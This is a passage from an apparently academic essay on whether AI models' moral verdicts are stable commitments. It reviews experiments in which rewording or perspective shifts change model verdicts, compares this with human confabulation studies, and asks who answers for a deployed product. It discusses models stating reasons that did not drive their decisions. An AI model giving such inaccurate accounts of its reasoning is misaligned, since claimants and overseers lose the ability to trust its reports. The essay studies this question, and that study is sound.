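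This is the best evidence against the idea that a model's moral verdicts are just the result of random sampling. But the dilemmas were well known and may have been in the models' training data. Stability is also not enough to make a position a commitment, since a good thermometer gives stable readings without being committed to anything. Fleig-Goldstein would ask whether a model kept acting on its position when doing so became harder.

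Verdicts on everyday cases were less stable in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the question would, but retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3%. A claimant might therefore get one answer if she wrote to office C herself and another if a social worker described her case. Much of the instability was in ambiguous cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, while verdicts blaming the other party changed only 8.9%. Models built for extended reasoning changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the experimenters rearranged the instructions.

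When the experimenters left out the instruction to judge, verdicts differed from the original ones more than half the time. This does not necessarily contradict Huang's finding about free text, because Huang asked the models to state a decision. Without that request, many replies offered sympathy and practical advice, and about a fifth gave no verdict.

### Invented reasons in people

People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the rightmost pair, but none mentioned its position, and when the experimenters suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

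Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found a similar effect with moral opinions in 2012. Their questionnaire secretly reversed some of the moral statements people had just rated. When the experimenters asked participants to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said.

We therefore cannot require office C always to know what moved it, since hardly any person would meet that requirement. It is fairer to give people and models the same task. In Cheung and colleagues' comparison, people did better than models because people's advice did not reverse when the wording changed. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, compared six models with lay people and philosophers, and found several models worse than people at picking out morally relevant details among irrelevant ones. Newer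 models may do better on both tasks.

What happens after someone exposes an invented reason matters more. A shopper who learns about the effect of position can look at the stockings again and admit that she has no reason to prefer one pair. The manager could do the same if someone showed him that he had been refusing people with foreign names more often than others, whatever reasons he had written on their forms. He would have to reopen the cases and decide them properly, but he could do that without remembering what had moved him. To test office C, we would show it that its stated reason had made no difference, then check whether it changed its decision or only its explanation.

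### Who would be answering

If office C passed that test, it would still be unclear what had answered the claimant. One candidate is the trained weights, which carry whatever stable positions the model has. But the same weights may be producing letters to thousands of other people, and they keep no trace of her letter or of office C's reply.

A single conversation can change in response to her objection. It can also keep a small promise, such as one to explain the appeals procedure in the next paragraph. But office C promised to do better in future, and a single conversation can't keep that promise because it will be over before the next hospital patient writes.

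The deployed product includes the weights, the instructions that the office or its supplier has added, and any records it can consult. If the product stored the promise and consulted it whenever a hospital patient claimed, it could keep it, as a man with severe memory loss can keep appointments by using a diary. The product is also what researchers usually test. van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts by moving the same instructions into the system message, where companies set up their products. Huang treats the version, the settings and the date as part of what the experiment measured, and reports a case in which behaviour changed under the same model name.

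A company can change its product whenever it likes. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts on how its model Claude should behave, finds that the company's judgments often enter earlier, through its choice of principles, prompts and thresholds. If the supplier replaced office C's model overnight, the promise would survive only if someone had arranged to pass it on to the new model. Volkswagen's new managers could take over the company's old commitments because they could consider what it had said and decide to stand by it. The new model might do the same, or it might only apply an entry in a file, as office A does.

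Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no experiment on a model could settle whether it undertakes commitments, because someone who undertakes a commitment takes up a position among people who can challenge her, penalise her and stop trusting her word. On this view, even perfect self-reports would not give a model such a position, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could.

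This is a good reason not to treat accurate self-reports as accountability. But people consider ability when they give someone such a position. We let a teenager sign contracts once we think she can understand them and keep to them, and an office deciding whether to let claimants rely on a model's word would need similar evidence. It would also have to decide whether, if the model broke its word, claimants should stop trusting the weights, which other offices may also be using, or only the product this office had set up.
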